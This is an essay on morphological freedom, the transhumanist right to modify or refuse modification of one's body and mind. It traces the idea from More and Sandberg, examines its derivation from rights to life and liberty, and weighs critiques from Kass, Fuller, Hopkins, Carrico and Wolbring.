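# Morphological freedom and the case against imposing a single future

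## What is morphological freedom, and where does the idea come from?

Morphological freedom is the moral right to modify one's own body and mind, or to refuse modification. The term comes from transhumanism, the view that people may and should be able to use technology to overcome human biological limits. The right covers ordinary acts, such as dyeing one's hair or taking antibiotics, and acts that nobody can yet perform, such as moving a mind from a brain to a computer. Transhumanists have also used it to argue more broadly that people should have many ways of living open to them, and that nobody should impose one ideal society on everyone.

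### Enhancement, extension and expression

Todd Huffman implanted a magnet in one of his fingertips, and he can feel its microscopic movements near a magnetic field. He turned out to be more sensitive to the oscillating fields of motors and live cables than to the static magnets he had expected to notice. He can also tell a magnetic vibration from a mechanical one, for example when he touches a frying pan on an induction stove. Anders Sandberg reports in *Morphological freedom and the limits to transforming the body* that Huffman expected no practical use from the implant and wanted to find out what magnetic sensing is like. Huffman told him that the benefit was hard to analyse because the implant had changed his whole conception of the objects around him.

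Sandberg, who came to the subject from neuroscience and is one of the main theorists of the right to morphological freedom, contrasts the magnet with more familiar ways of altering oneself. An enhancement improves a capacity a person already has. The mathematician Paul Erdős, for example, attempted enhancement by taking amphetamines for the last 25 years of his life, evidently believing he did better mathematics on them. Huffman's magnet is an extension, which adds a capacity humans did not have.

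The difference affects how anyone could judge the result. Erdős could in principle have compared his output with and without the drug, but Huffman had no human range of magnetic sensing to compare his own against. Sandberg thinks this is why extensions leave the species-typical range so easily, while enhancements have to improve on a body that evolution has already tuned and usually make something else worse. The difference also means that the uses of a new sense may become clear only to someone who already has it.

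Sandberg classes changes that have no function to measure as expression. Erik Sprague, who performs as the Lizardman, has tattooed himself, split his tongue, sharpened his teeth and added implants to look like a human lizard. He took the idea from Ludwig Wittgenstein's philosophy of language, in which things with the same name need not have any one feature in common, only a family resemblance. Sprague wanted to see how permanently changing his body's surface would alter other people's perception of him as a "human" or a "person". The Australian artist Stelarc, who has grown an artificial ear on his arm, is another example.

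The boundaries are not sharp. Neil Harbisson is colour-blind and wears an antenna, surgically fixed to his skull, whose camera turns colours into tones. Sandberg counts this as an extension, because no human had heard colours this way before. One could as easily call it a repair, because it substitutes for the colour vision that most people have and Harbisson lacks. Nobody knows whether his experience of colour resembles anyone else's.

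### Posthumans and bioconservatives

A posthuman is a descendant of humans whose capacities go far beyond the present human range. The most widely used account of the dispute over whether such beings would be welcome is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (2005). Bostrom imagines posthumans with indefinitely long healthy lives, far greater intellects than anyone now living, control over their own emotions and perhaps new senses. Neither Huffman nor Harbisson comes close to this. Nor do the inhabitants of Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, whom critics of transhumanism often cite as a warning. Bostrom points out that their rulers have stunted most of them, so their capacities are in many respects below ours.

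A bioconservative opposes the technological alteration of human nature or would tightly restrict it. *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (Bostrom, 2005) places both religious conservatives and left-wing environmentalists in this camp, though their reasons differ. Leon Kass, who chaired President George W. Bush's Council on Bioethics, fears that mastery over human nature would drain the meaning from sex, work, eating and the course of a life. Francis Fukuyama believes political equality rests on some essential quality that all humans share, and he fears that enhancement might destroy that quality. These summaries come from an opponent of bioconservatism, since Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association. He also notes that bioconservatives and transhumanists agree that the coercive eugenics programmes of the twentieth century were wrong.

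### From an ability to a right

Transhumanists like to trace their ideas back centuries. Max More's *The Philosophy of Transhumanism* quotes Pico della Mirandola's *Oration on the Dignity of Man* of 1486, in which God tells Adam that he has received no fixed abode and no form that is his alone. In 1957, the biologist Julian Huxley used the word "transhumanism" for the idea of man "transcending himself" while remaining human. The modern movement is much younger. More, who had emigrated from Britain to California, started the magazine *Extropy* with Tom Morrow in 1988. In 1992 the two founded the Extropy Institute, whose conferences and mailing list connected scattered enthusiasts for life extension, space settlement and artificial intelligence. They used "extropy" as a metaphorical opposite of entropy, meaning order, intelligence and the capacity to improve.

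This circle coined the term "morphological freedom". Writers usually credit it to More's article "Technological Self-Transformation", which appeared in the Extropy Institute's *Extropy* (1993). The phrase may be slightly older, since More (2001) dated his definition to April 1992 in an online glossary. He defined it as the "ability to alter bodily form at will" through surgery, genetic engineering, nanotechnology (building machines at the scale of molecules) and uploading (transferring a personality from a brain to a computer).

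For More, then, the term meant a power. How much of it a person has depends on the state of technology, so a surgeon or an engineer can increase it. The definition leaves open whether other people may stop someone from using this power or insist that someone use it. More later kept the same sense when listing "freedom of form", alongside greater physical capability, among the things posthumans would enjoy.

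Sandberg treated morphological freedom as a right rather than an ability in a talk at a transhumanist conference in Berlin in June 2001, which was published twelve years later. Sandberg (2013), in *Morphological Freedom*, defines it as an extension of the right to one's body, "the right to modify oneself according to one's desires", and derives it from the rights to life and to freedom. He also held that nobody may prevent a person from changing or force them to change. In his later chapter he mentions the older definition but sets it aside in favour of "the moral right to do so or not".

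The idea that staying the same is also a choice was not entirely new. More (1998) had written in *The Extropian Principles* that "we decide for ourselves in what ways to change or to stay the same". But More was describing an attitude he admired, which he called self-direction, while Sandberg argued that other people have a duty to respect that choice.

### Why the right to refuse matters

Morphological freedom includes the right to refuse changes to one's body, and Sandberg calls protection against coercive biomedicine possibly the most compelling reason for accepting it at all. He worries about governments and large organisations, which he argues have historically committed the worst abuses of biomedicine. An individual who makes a bad decision about a body mostly harms one person, while a government applies its bad decision to everyone, and the people affected have little recourse.

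He illustrates the point with an imagined health official in a country whose public health system pays for disabled people's care. New treatments can restore function to many of them, and because curing them would save money, the official is tempted to make the cure compulsory. Many disabled people would want it. Others have spent years building a life and a self-image around the body they have, and would experience the cure as an attack on their dignity. The official would seriously harm them while believing that he was doing good.

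Sandberg thinks a law against compulsory treatment would be better than nothing but too weak. An official could obey it and still declare publicly that disabled people who decline the cure are irresponsible and waste public money. Sandberg argues that these people need protection for having a different body, in law and in public attitudes, which a ban on forced procedures does not provide.

Sandberg also gives a political reason for protecting the right to change one's body together with the right to refuse change. If a law only guards people against new technology, its support depends on how much they fear the technology, and that fear fades as the technology becomes familiar. The law may then lose its defenders while the danger of abuse remains. A right that covers both changing and refusing draws support from people who want the new treatments and people who want to be left alone, and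 he predicts that they will come to see the two freedoms as "two sides of the same coin". Sandberg offers no data for this forecast about public opinion, but it does explain why he rejects a narrower right that protects only people whose bodies differ through illness or accident. He expects the line between a natural body and a chosen one to become steadily harder to draw.

Sandberg holds that morphological freedom is a negative right, which is a right to be free from interference. If Huffman has a negative right to his magnet, nobody may forbid the implant or remove it against his will. A positive right is a right to be given help or resources. If Huffman had a positive right to the magnet, somebody would also owe him the operation or the money for it. Defenders of morphological freedom disagree about whether the right should extend that far. Sandberg limited his talk to adults who give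 informed consent, meaning that they are able to decide and they agree freely to a procedure after understanding what it involves and what it risks. He set aside mental illness, beings who are not yet persons, and deliberate changes to the brain's motivation systems, because in these cases it is unclear whose will should count.

Bostrom uses the term much as Sandberg does, but he distinguishes it from reproductive freedom. For Bostrom, morphological freedom is individuals' broad discretion over which technologies to apply to themselves, while reproductive freedom is parents' discretion over which technologies to use in having children. He defends both, but when parents select a child's genes, the child is the one who lives with the result.

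### The Declaration and the Bill of Rights

The transhumanist movement has tried more than once to put individual choice into a founding text, and the wording has changed. In March 1998, Bostrom circulated a draft, *Transhumanist Principles 2.1* (Bostrom, 1998), with comments from More, Sandberg and others. Its fourth article advocated a "moral right for those who so wish" to use technology to enlarge their powers of mind and body and to gain more control over nature. The draft ended with a disclaimer that most transhumanists believe in individual freedom but that transhumanism itself is politically neutral. By 2002, the drafters had added reproductive capacities to the article and replaced control over nature with "control over their own lives". That version is an appendix to *A History of Transhumanist Thought*.

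The current text of *The Transhumanist Declaration* (Baily, Sandberg and colleagues, 1998) dates from March 2009, when the board of Humanity+, the successor to the World Transhumanist Association, adopted it. Its eighth and last article supports "allowing individuals wide personal choice over how they enable their lives". The choices listed include aids to memory and concentration, life extension, reproductive technologies and cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of later revival. The article no longer claims a moral right. It states only a policy preference, though the sixth article makes a general request that policy makers respect "autonomy and individual rights". None of these versions uses the phrase "morphological freedom" or states a right to refuse. The clause that came closest to such a right, "For those who so wish", was dropped from the current text.

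Zoltan Istvan, who was running for president of the United States as a transhumanist, put the idea more bluntly. On 14 December 2015 he posted a one-page Transhumanist Bill of Rights on a wall of the Capitol in Washington. The third of its six articles commits humans, cyborgs, sentient artificial intelligences and other advanced life forms to uphold morphological freedom, which Istvan defined as the right to do "whatever one wants" with one's physical attributes or intelligence "so long as it doesn't hurt anyone else". This presumably includes the right to refuse modification, though he did not say so.

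Istvan's Bill combines a very wide personal liberty with a public commitment to the particular goal of extending life. Under its second article, no cultural, ethnic or religious perspective may impede life extension science through government policy, "under penalty of law". The sixth would have every government classify involuntary ageing as a disease and work to extend its citizens' lives. Members of the US Transhumanist Party later revised the Bill by ranked voting, and by the end of 2018 it had grown to about four times its original length.

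### One body and many futures

A designed utopia is a single plan for the good society, meant for everyone. Some transhumanists have written such plans, but More rejected the whole genre. In *The Extropian Principles* he proposed to replace the perfect society with what he called an "extropia", an open framework in which individuals and voluntary groups build whatever institutions they like, including strict and hierarchical ones, provided that members remain free to leave. Bostrom reaches a similar position on bodily enhancement, writing that people will differ profoundly over it and so "it is crucial that no one solution be imposed on everyone from above".

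The danger he has in mind would be greatest under a singleton, a single decision-maker, human or artificial, with effective control over the whole world. With many governments, a person who dislikes one government's rules about bodies may find another with different rules, but a singleton's rules would apply everywhere.

Both writers present the right over one's body alongside the preference for many futures, but the two are distinct. The right belongs to one person and concerns that person's body and mind, while a future is shared and made up of laws, customs, markets and neighbours. A population in which everybody held the right might still choose the same few changes and end up more alike than before. A world of very different societies might include some that forbid their members to modify themselves at all. This raises the question of whether a right over one's own body supports a world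 of many different futures, or whether such a world needs a separate defence.

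## Does a right to one's body include a right to change it?

Most people accept that nobody may cut into them or drug them without their consent, but far fewer would conclude that they have a right to put a magnet in a fingertip. In his 2001 talk, Sandberg tried to derive the second belief from the first in small steps, many of which he took from the rights theorists Ingemar Nordin and Tibor Machan.

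### From a right to life to a right over the brain

Sandberg starts with the right to life, which he understands as a right not to have other people prevent one's survival. He adds a right to seek happiness, since a freedom to live would be worth little without the chance of a happy life. He derives a right to liberty from these two. People cannot look after their survival unless they can act in their own interest, and because they have different ideas of happiness, they need the freedom to pursue different things. Even people who want the same thing disagree about how to get it, so they need the freedom to try several methods and compare the results.

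Sandberg derives a right to one's body from the rights to life and liberty. Anyone who can threaten a person's body can make that person obey, and someone who must obey to survive is not free. He then combines the right to one's body with the right to liberty to reach a right to modify the body. If someone's pursuit of happiness requires a bodily change, whether dyed hair or a change of sex, then that person's liberty must include making the change. Finally, he extends the right to the brain, arguing that freedom of thought implies freedom of brain activity and that forbidding a change in brain structure keeps people from mental states they could otherwise have reached.

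A sceptic about moral rights can reject Sandberg's argument at its first step. Jeremy Bentham called natural rights "nonsense upon stilts", and Sandberg concedes in his later chapter, published in 2017, that many people still doubt that rights are fundamental norms. He replies that if rights exist at all, even as cultural inventions for protecting people, they will include life and liberty. That seems fair, but critics who accept rights to life and liberty and reject a later step are harder to answer.

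Sandberg's argument for a right over one's body is strong, but it does not establish a right to change that body. The danger he describes comes from other people, so it supports a duty on them to leave one's body alone. *Defending an inclusive right to genital and bodily integrity for children* distinguishes bodily integrity, which requires others to respect a person's body and not coerce it, from bodily autonomy, and treats neither as reducible to the other. Given this distinction, a government could fully protect everyone's bodily integrity while banning tattoos.

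The right to modify the body therefore has to come mainly from liberty. The argument depends most on this step, which is also the easiest for a critic to reject. A person's happiness may require something, such as somebody else's job, without giving them a right to it. The right to one's body removes the most common objection, that the thing belongs to someone else. But Sandberg still needs the premise that people may do whatever their happiness requires with what is theirs, so long as they respect everyone else's rights. Someone who thinks of liberty as a list of particular freedoms, such as speech, worship and movement, can accept the rest of the argument so far and deny that premise.

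Sandberg's chapter gives a second argument for the same conclusion. Learning a skill changes the brain, so preventing all change would prevent learning. He suggests that deliberately changing oneself is part of being a person, in which case taking away the right would take away something of the person too. This works well against a ban on all self-change, but no one proposes such a ban. A critic can still say that personhood depends only on changes that come through practice and understanding, not on those that a drug or an implant makes directly.

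Applying the right to the brain is a bolder step still. Freedom of thought usually protects thoughts that people can already have, but Sandberg extends it to thoughts they could have only after their brains are altered. On that reading, a law against any mind-altering drug would infringe freedom of thought, a result some libertarians would welcome. Sandberg set aside the brain's motivation systems, so his argument does not cover the changes that would most alter what a person wants.

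One quick argument for a right to change one's body is that people own their bodies as they own their furniture, and ownership includes the right to alter what one owns. Carrico (2006), in a blog post on the term "morphological freedom", reads Sandberg this way and traces his right to a conventional liberal doctrine of self-ownership. But owners can normally sell what they own, and many people who would defend a tattoo would object to a market in kidneys. *An Innate Despair* (2024), a critique of transhumanism, also argues that morphological freedom makes the body something external to the person, replaceable and only arbitrarily related to them. This criticism fits the ownership argument better than it fits Sandberg, who denies any dividing line between body and mind and calls both "part of ourselves".

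Sandberg concludes that morphological freedom "derives from and is necessary for other important rights". This is a derivation, and also what philosophers of human rights call a linkage argument. *Linkage Arguments For and Against Rights* (Nickel, 2022) describes such arguments as defending a controversial right by claiming that it gives very useful support to rights that people already accept. As a linkage argument, Sandberg's case is much stronger for some changes than for others. Antibiotics directly serve the right to life, but green skin, Sandberg's example of a change that others need not support, does not. Green skin serves the pursuit of happiness only for the few people who want it.

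So the derivation supports rights to many particular modifications better than it supports a single right to all of them. Sandberg still wants the single right, for a practical reason. People argue separately about doping, euthanasia, abortion and medical privacy, and he fears that without a common principle they will reach unrelated judgements that fail whenever a new technology arrives.

### The right in Hohfeld's terms

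The American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld analysed rights into four basic components, which combine to form familiar rights. Sandberg's 2017 chapter applies two of them to morphological freedom, which is a liberty because a person has no duty to refrain from changing their body, and a claim because other people have a duty not to interfere.

A person can have a liberty to do something without a claim against interference, or the reverse. Suppose Todd Huffman had the liberty to implant his magnet but no such claim. He would do nothing wrong by having the operation, and neither would his neighbours by blocking the clinic door. Now suppose he had the claim but not the liberty, perhaps because he had promised his wife to stay as he was. He would wrong her by going ahead, but the neighbours would still have to let him through. Sandberg needs both the liberty and the claim. His derivation relies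 heavily on the danger of coercion, but that danger supports a claim against being changed by force, not a liberty to change or a claim against people who would prevent it.

Hohfeld's other two components concern who can alter these liberties and duties. In *Review of the cyborg bill of rights 1.0*, a blog post about Rich MacKinnon's proposed charter for people with technological implants, Sandberg applies them to the body as well. A power is the ability to change someone's rights or duties. Patients use one when they allow a doctor to operate, and they can withdraw that permission at any time. This power matters in practice because few people can operate on themselves. Without it, a surgeon who implanted a magnet at Huffman's request would be committing an assault. An immunity is protection against someone else's power. If a person has an immunity to forced bodily change, an official cannot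 remove it by signing an order.

Stating the right in this way also shows that Sandberg changed his position. In 2001 he said that a person's obligations to others could not overrule morphological freedom under any social circumstances. In 2017 he wrote that other moral duties limit the liberty. The later version is easier to believe. A surgeon on call should not spend the evening trying out a sedative, and it would be odd to say that a basic right entitles her to do so. But if duties can limit the liberty, someone has to say which duties do and how far. Sandberg admits that the right alone gives little help with that, and he turns to the reasons for having the right to find its limits.

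### Three foundations and a hard case

The philosopher Patrick Hopkins worried that people claim rights too easily. Hopkins (2008), in *Is enhancement worthy of being a right?*, points out that the Universal Declaration of Human Rights includes a right to paid holidays, that an American campaign group has declared a right to be born without genetic manipulation, and that the bioethicist Daniel Callahan asserted a right to a unique genetic identity. There is no agreed test for telling a real right from a strong wish, so anyone who proposes a new right has to argue for it. Hopkins finds three ways to do so. A right may serve the natural ends of human beings, protect their basic interests, or protect their autonomy, meaning their capacity to choose for themselves.

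The three agree about many ordinary cases, such as a treatment that makes a healthy person live longer. They disagree about a gifted physicist who wants an operation that will permanently lower her intelligence. She is an adult who understands the procedure, nobody is pressuring her, and she believes she would be happier with a quieter mind.

If choice alone matters, a brilliant physicist may have an operation that lowers her intelligence, provided that it harms nobody else. Hopkins regards this as the weakness of pure autonomy, because it supports a right to impair oneself exactly as much as a right to enhance oneself, and so gives no reason to think enhancement worth protecting. He compares pure autonomy to a teenager's demand to stay out late. Older accounts of autonomy valued choice because rational people can govern themselves. Sandberg infers that a right based on such an account cannot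 cover a change that destroys self-government. The physicist could then choose to have average intelligence, since average people run their own lives, but not an operation that left others to make her decisions.

A Kantian might object to some of the changes people make to their own bodies. *A Kantian ethics approach to moral bioenhancement* describes Kant's view that people who do something degrading to their own bodies lose their worth as persons, along with the objection that people disagree widely about what counts as degrading. Deliberately giving up a talent, for example, may or may not count.

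An interest, in Hopkins's sense, is something a person needs for a good life, whether or not they want it. His list includes life, health, friendship, play, religion and the pursuit of knowledge. If the right rests on interests, how much cognitive capacity the physicist loses matters less than what she gets in return. Sandberg thinks a permanent loss of cognitive capacity would be against a person's interests "in nearly all cases". An exception might be a patient whose surgeon can stop her life-threatening seizures only by removing tissue she needs for memory. The physicist may have a similar case if her racing mind is making her ill. If she merely finds cleverness tiresome, she probably does not, and the right would not cover even a small reduction that left her fully able to run her life.

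Whether the physicist's operation goes against human nature depends on what one thinks human nature is. Hopkins says that people naturally seek more knowledge and greater control of themselves, and the operation works against both. Sandberg, like Pico della Mirandola, puts the capacity for self-change at the centre. He notes the paradox that this capacity then becomes the one thing a person must not give up. On his view, the chance that she could never again remake herself would count against the operation. A drastic reduction that she could later reverse might be acceptable, but a permanent one that ended this capacity would not.

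Hopkins prefers to base the right on interests because they explain why enhancement is worth having, and Sandberg describes his own framework as largely interest-based. This approach has two problems. It does not easily justify extensions such as magnetic sensing, which serves nothing on Hopkins's list unless one counts Huffman's curiosity. More seriously, if the right protects only what is truly good for people, somebody else may claim to know what that is better than they do. Sandberg's health official, with his compulsory cure, could sincerely say that hearing or walking is in everyone's interest. A disabled person could answer him much more simply by appealing to autonomy, but a right based on autonomy would also have to let the physicist go ahead with at least the milder operation.

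### Kass and the appeal to human nature

About two weeks before Sandberg spoke in Berlin, Leon Kass told a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives that human nature "lies on the operating table". Kass (2001), in *The Ethics of Cloning*, was supporting a ban on human cloning. Much of his case concerned the child, who has no say in being cloned, and decisions made for children raise separate problems. But he also raised an objection that applies to adults choosing freely. In *Brave New World*, a world state drugs and conditions its citizens into shallow contentment. Kass thinks people could end up the same way without being forced, because biotechnology will offer what they most want, including health, comfort, pleasure and long life, and they would accept each offer separately without ever choosing the overall result.

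A right to refuse does not protect against this, because nobody in Kass's story wants to refuse. Kass's objection is better than the familiar one about tyrants forcing changes on people's bodies.

Sandberg replies that self-change is part of human nature. He says people in every known culture have tried to define and alter themselves, so a humanity without this drive would be unnatural. He sees no contradiction in a nature that seeks its own overthrow; it would simply be transitory. Hopkins adds that transhumanists and their conservative critics agree more than they appear to. Both believe human nature is grounded in biology, while others think culture and language can remake people entirely. If culture could do that, there would be little need for biotechnology.

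The reply succeeds against anyone who says that wanting to change oneself is unnatural, but it does not answer Kass's main point. People also have a natural drive towards comfort, and Kass fears what will happen when they can satisfy it completely. To answer him, Sandberg would have to show that people will use the new powers for something better than contentment. Sandberg predicts that they will, while Kass predicted the opposite about the same culture. Sandberg's reasons are that western societies increasingly prize individuality and that some people always hold back from whatever the majority adopts.

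Part of the dispute is also about what "human" means. Kass writes, "No friend of humanity cheers for a post-human future." The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Enhancement* traces many apparent disagreements in this debate to two uses of "human", one for members of the species and one for members of the moral community. A being could leave the species and still love, grieve and keep promises. Kass has good reason to dread losing these capacities, but he needs a further argument that they would disappear along with the present human body.

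### Fuller and the equality behind the social contract

Sandberg's premises, life and liberty, resemble those of John Locke, and transhumanists often present morphological freedom as the logical conclusion of Locke's liberalism. Fuller (2016), in *Morphological Freedom and the Question of Responsibility and Representation in Transhumanism*, denies that the extension is that simple. On his reading, Locke assumed that people are roughly equal by nature. Their talents differ, but everyone has strengths and vulnerabilities, and everyone dies. They therefore need one another about equally, which gives everyone a reason to accept common rules. Fuller considers this equality an empirical assumption that may become false if people can redesign themselves.

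Sandberg can keep his derivation without the assumption. He argues from what each person needs to live and seek happiness, and an unusually strong person needs freedom as much as a weak one. In his review of the cyborg charter, he says that any moral agent holds rights, whatever it is made of. People with unequal powers can then have equal standing, as an athlete and a bedridden person already do.

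Fuller's point does threaten people's reason for respecting one another's rights. If some people become so capable that they no longer need the rest, they lose one motive for respecting the others' rights, even if their duties stay the same. This problem arises when many people exercise the right to change their bodies over a long time, so it can't be found by considering only a single person's happiness.

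Fuller also describes a more exotic difficulty, in which a computer simulates a thousand people from scans of their brains. As the simulated people interact, they might acquire versions of each other's memories until it became hard to say where one person stopped and the next began. Sandberg raises much the same problem when he imagines one cyborg giving part of her brain to another. A right to one's own body presupposes that people can tell whose body it is, and for adults alive today they nearly always can.

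### Do the right to change and the right to refuse support each other?

Kass and Sandberg both feared a society that remade people. Kass wanted to stop a technology at the start, but Sandberg thinks such bans cannot prevent coercion efficiently, because researchers in many countries are developing the same techniques for legitimate reasons. He prefers a widely accepted right to control one's own body, which would make compulsory changes harder to argue for.

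Sandberg uses UNESCO's declaration on the human genome to show the weakness of purely protective rules. As he describes it, the declaration gives children a right to be born with an unmodified genome but also demands the best possible health for them. These conflict when a modification would make a child healthier. Surgeons already operate on fetuses with certain birth defects, and he thinks this alters the future person far more than any genetic change that was possible when he spoke. A rule that singles out one technique will look arbitrary once doctors can achieve the same result with another.

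These are good reasons to distrust bans on particular technologies, but it is less clear that a right to refuse requires a right to change. Patients in many countries can refuse treatment without having a general right to enhancement. People also seem to treat refusal as separate. *The "spare parts person"?* reports focus groups on organ donation in which participants from several European countries vehemently insisted on a right to refuse when discussing a duty to donate. The researchers distinguished this defensive idea from a second conception of bodily self-determination. A handful of discussions about organs cannot settle how people would think about implants, but they suggest that the defensive right can have strong support by itself.

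In *Indivisibility and Linkage Arguments*, Nickel distinguishes rights that are highly useful to each other from rights that are indispensable to each other. Sandberg's evidence supports usefulness at most. The political alliance he predicts between the two groups could break, because enthusiasts for a treatment might come to resent the people who refuse it, especially if the refusals cost them money.

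The two rights may be more deeply connected by what they protect. Farbod Akhlaghi argued in 2023 that people have a right to make transformative choices, which change their values in ways they cannot foresee. Silver (2026), in *Don't Tell Me to Change*, defends the opposite right, to refuse such changes. He gives the example of Samuel, a strong student of seventeen who could skip his last year of school and go to university early. Silver thinks Samuel's parents would wrong him by forcing him to go, even if it made him happier. Silver bases both rights on self-authorship, a person's part in making himself who he is. Samuel could exercise it by leaving to find out who he would become, or by staying to finish what he had begun. Silver leaves open whether this makes one right or two.

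Silver ties the right to a history of autonomous choices, so his account fits the disabled people Sandberg describes who have built their lives around the bodies they have better than it fits someone who lost a leg last week and has not yet adapted to the loss. He accepts that a person who has only just become autonomous would not have the right. He also allows that a person may be morally required to undergo a transformation despite having a right against it, whereas in Sandberg's 2001 account nothing overrides the right.

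The right to change one's body and the right to refuse changes need not be equally strong, even if both rest on self-authorship. A government that forbids Huffman's magnet closes off one way he might have developed. Implanting a magnet in him against his will seems plainly worse, because it uses his body to close off the life he has already chosen. A critic could therefore accept self-authorship, treat the right to refuse as nearly absolute, and still let ordinary reasons of public policy outweigh the right to change.

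What counts as interference is also uncertain. *Is There a Right to Revelatory Autonomy?* (2025), a critique of Akhlaghi's proposal, notes that he counts even rational persuasion. On that view, a friend who calmly talked Huffman out of his magnet would violate Huffman's rights, which is hard to accept. Yet Sandberg wants protection against a health official who only calls disabled people irresponsible and forces nobody. The difference may be that the official can make refusal harder without passing a law, and speaks for the people who pay for disabled people's care.

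### Danger to oneself

Elizabeth Parrish, the head of the company BioViva, says that a clinic outside the United States gave her extra genes for follistatin, a protein that makes muscle grow, and telomerase, a protein that helps regulate ageing. When Sandberg described her case, nobody knew whether the treatment had helped, and he pointed out that even a good result in one person might be chance. Parrish justifies the treatment as self-defence against ageing, which she regards as a fatal hereditary disease. Many societies let terminally ill patients try unproven treatments because they have little to lose, and on her view everyone is in that position.

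Sandberg accepts that some changes are too dangerous to make. The usual test compares risk with benefit, but he doubts that it works when the benefit is artistic or spiritual, or is a new sense that only one person has. He proposes looking instead at how people handle the risk. Huffman carefully analysed how to make his implant safer, and some students who take stimulants check the chemical composition of their pills. Someone who takes no precautions gives others reason to doubt that he is choosing rationally.

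To separate risky enhancement from self-harm, Sandberg asks whether the person would still go ahead if a doctor could supervise or perform the procedure with complete pain relief. Someone who wanted the pain rather than the result would lose interest. By this test, some of the people who have drilled holes in their own skulls to try to improve their minds are competent to decide, though Sandberg finds their standards of evidence poor. The test could misjudge some artists. In the 1970s Stelarc hung himself above streets from hooks through his skin. Endurance may be part of such a performer's work, so he could refuse pain relief without being ill.

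Scientists have long experimented on themselves, and the arguments over the practice apply to Parrish too. A researcher who is her own subject knows more about the risks than any volunteer she could recruit, so her consent is unusually well informed. She also observes the effects firsthand. Critics cite damage from repeated experiments, unhealthy motives, overconfidence in one's own observations and how little anyone can learn from a single subject. They also worry that a scientist who takes a risk puts pressure on the rest of the team to do the same. In 1997 N. L. London and W. T. London proposed that ethics boards review self-experiments like any others, since an injury to a researcher is as bad as an injury to a volunteer.

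A board can refuse to let a university take part in a study without claiming authority over anyone's body, so their proposal is a less direct challenge to morphological freedom than it looks. The engineer Kevin Warwick had a transponder chip implanted in 1998 and a direct link between his nerves and a computer in 2002. He said he had no medical need and "just wanted to find out what it would be like". He felt a loss when the chip came out, because certain machines had become part of his image of his own body. A board could sensibly ask whether such a project was good science and who would follow up the effects. The argument from liberty applies instead to whether Warwick might do it at home with a willing surgeon.

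Sandberg also gives a practical reason for tolerance. Nobody can reliably predict what changing something as complex as a body will do, so people learn which changes are safe or worthwhile only when somebody tries them. He connects this with John Stuart Mill's "experiments in living", and suggests that those who go first may owe it to more cautious people to record what happened. The argument supports letting people take risks that fall on themselves. Sloat, in *Why Morphological Freedom Is a Fantasy*, objects that unlimited self-modification could endanger future generations. Where a change is heritable or contagious, this objection succeeds on Sandberg's own terms, because he does not allow people to harm others. He also says people should not unduly pass the costs of their changes on to society. A failed experiment that leaves someone needing lifelong care would do that, unless society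 were entitled to refuse that care.

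## Must society help people change, or only leave them alone?

The health official in Sandberg's example could save public money by making disabled people accept a cure that many of them do not want. One of them might be a deaf man whose interpreters and other support cost the state €30,000 a year. A €60,000 operation would let him hear and would pay for itself in two years. He has built his work, marriage and friendships in sign language, and he refuses the operation.

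If morphological freedom is a purely negative right, an official may not force a deaf man to have an operation that would cure his deafness, fine or imprison him for refusing, or stop him from having it if he later changes his mind. But the official may still put pressure on him by announcing that deaf people who decline the cure are wasting public money, or by ending payment for interpreters. Neither measure touches the man's body, though he could lose his job without an interpreter.

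Whether cutting off the interpreters counts as force depends on what the state owed the man. If he was entitled to them, the official is threatening to take them away unless he has surgery, and the threat works much like a fine. If they were a gift, the official is only ending the gift and offering a free operation. A right to be left alone cannot settle this, because it doesn't entitle him to anyone's help. Anyone who thinks the official is coercing him must therefore also accept some positive right, at least a right to support while he stays as he is.

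Sandberg seems to want that much, since the protection he asks for includes a law against discrimination. Such a law does more than leave people alone, because it restricts whom employers may turn away. He also says that compassion could oblige people to help one another, but he leaves it out of what he calls his "skeletal rights framework". An appeal to compassion does not help the deaf man much, because he cannot demand it as a right and the official already believes he is being compassionate.

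Sandberg defends only a negative right because he thinks people should not have to support changes they consider useless or wrong. That is a good reason not to make taxpayers fund green skin, but a weaker reason to refuse the deaf man, who wants help staying as he is. Someone could consistently accept a positive right to help with living in the body they have and reject a positive right to help with changing it.

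### What makes consent real

Carrico, in his 2006 blog post, criticized the negative right on different grounds. Sandberg's right covers adults who give informed consent, and Carrico asked what makes such consent possible. He complained that market libertarians treat any contract as consensual by definition, although people often sign under threat, on false information or because they have no decent alternative. He called that kind of consent vacuous. He argued that everyone needs trustworthy information, a basic guaranteed income and universal health care for consent to have substance, though he allowed that other democrats might propose a different set of conditions.

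Suppose a company pays volunteers to test a brain implant, and a woman joins because she is behind with her rent and the trial includes the only medical care she can get. Nobody has interfered with her, so a purely negative right seems to be satisfied. Carrico would say she has not really agreed. He feared that companies and armies would justify risky experiments on people like her by saying they had chosen to take part.

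This objection is harder for Sandberg to dismiss than a plea for generosity. If the woman's consent is not real, the surgeon wrongs her by Sandberg's own standard, because he changes her body without valid permission. The negative right then depends on some of the social provision it was supposed to leave out.

But Carrico's conditions for consent can also be too strict. Hardly any country has a guaranteed income, so requiring one would imply that almost nobody alive has ever consented to an operation, which is absurd. A government could even use the conditions to forbid poor people procedures that it lets rich people buy. It makes more sense to require more for consent as the risk rises. A person can consent to a magnet in a fingertip after learning about infection and scarring, but an irreversible brain implant should also require independent advice, time to think and a way to pay the rent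 without getting the implant.

Carrico also objected to what he saw as a bias towards intervention in the way transhumanists used the term "morphological freedom". He thought this freedom should protect people who decline a change as much as those who seek one. He denied that "enhancement" is a neutral word, since people want a capacity for some purpose. A planner who forgets this can impose his own taste on others in the name of optimal health.

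### Wolbring and the already able

Gregor Wolbring, a biochemist and disability scholar at the University of Calgary, once showed an audience the artificial legs he had worn while doing his doctorate and had since mostly stopped using. His 2011 lecture *The Realpolitik of Ableism* was about how societies decide which abilities a person must have. Disability activists coined "ableism" in the 1960s and 1970s, on the model of racism and sexism, to describe the preference for species-typical bodies and the bad treatment of everyone else. Wolbring uses the word more broadly, to mean treating an ability as essential and regarding anyone without it as deficient, whether the ability is walking, reasoning or being productive.

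Once enhancements are on sale, the abilities considered essential may change. Wolbring (2008), in *The Politics of Ableism*, predicted a class of "techno-poor disabled" people, who count as able today but cannot afford the new capacities or do not want them. Billions of people could become disabled without any change in their bodies. For any given product, he expected a jump in ability between those who have it and those who do not, rather than a bell curve.

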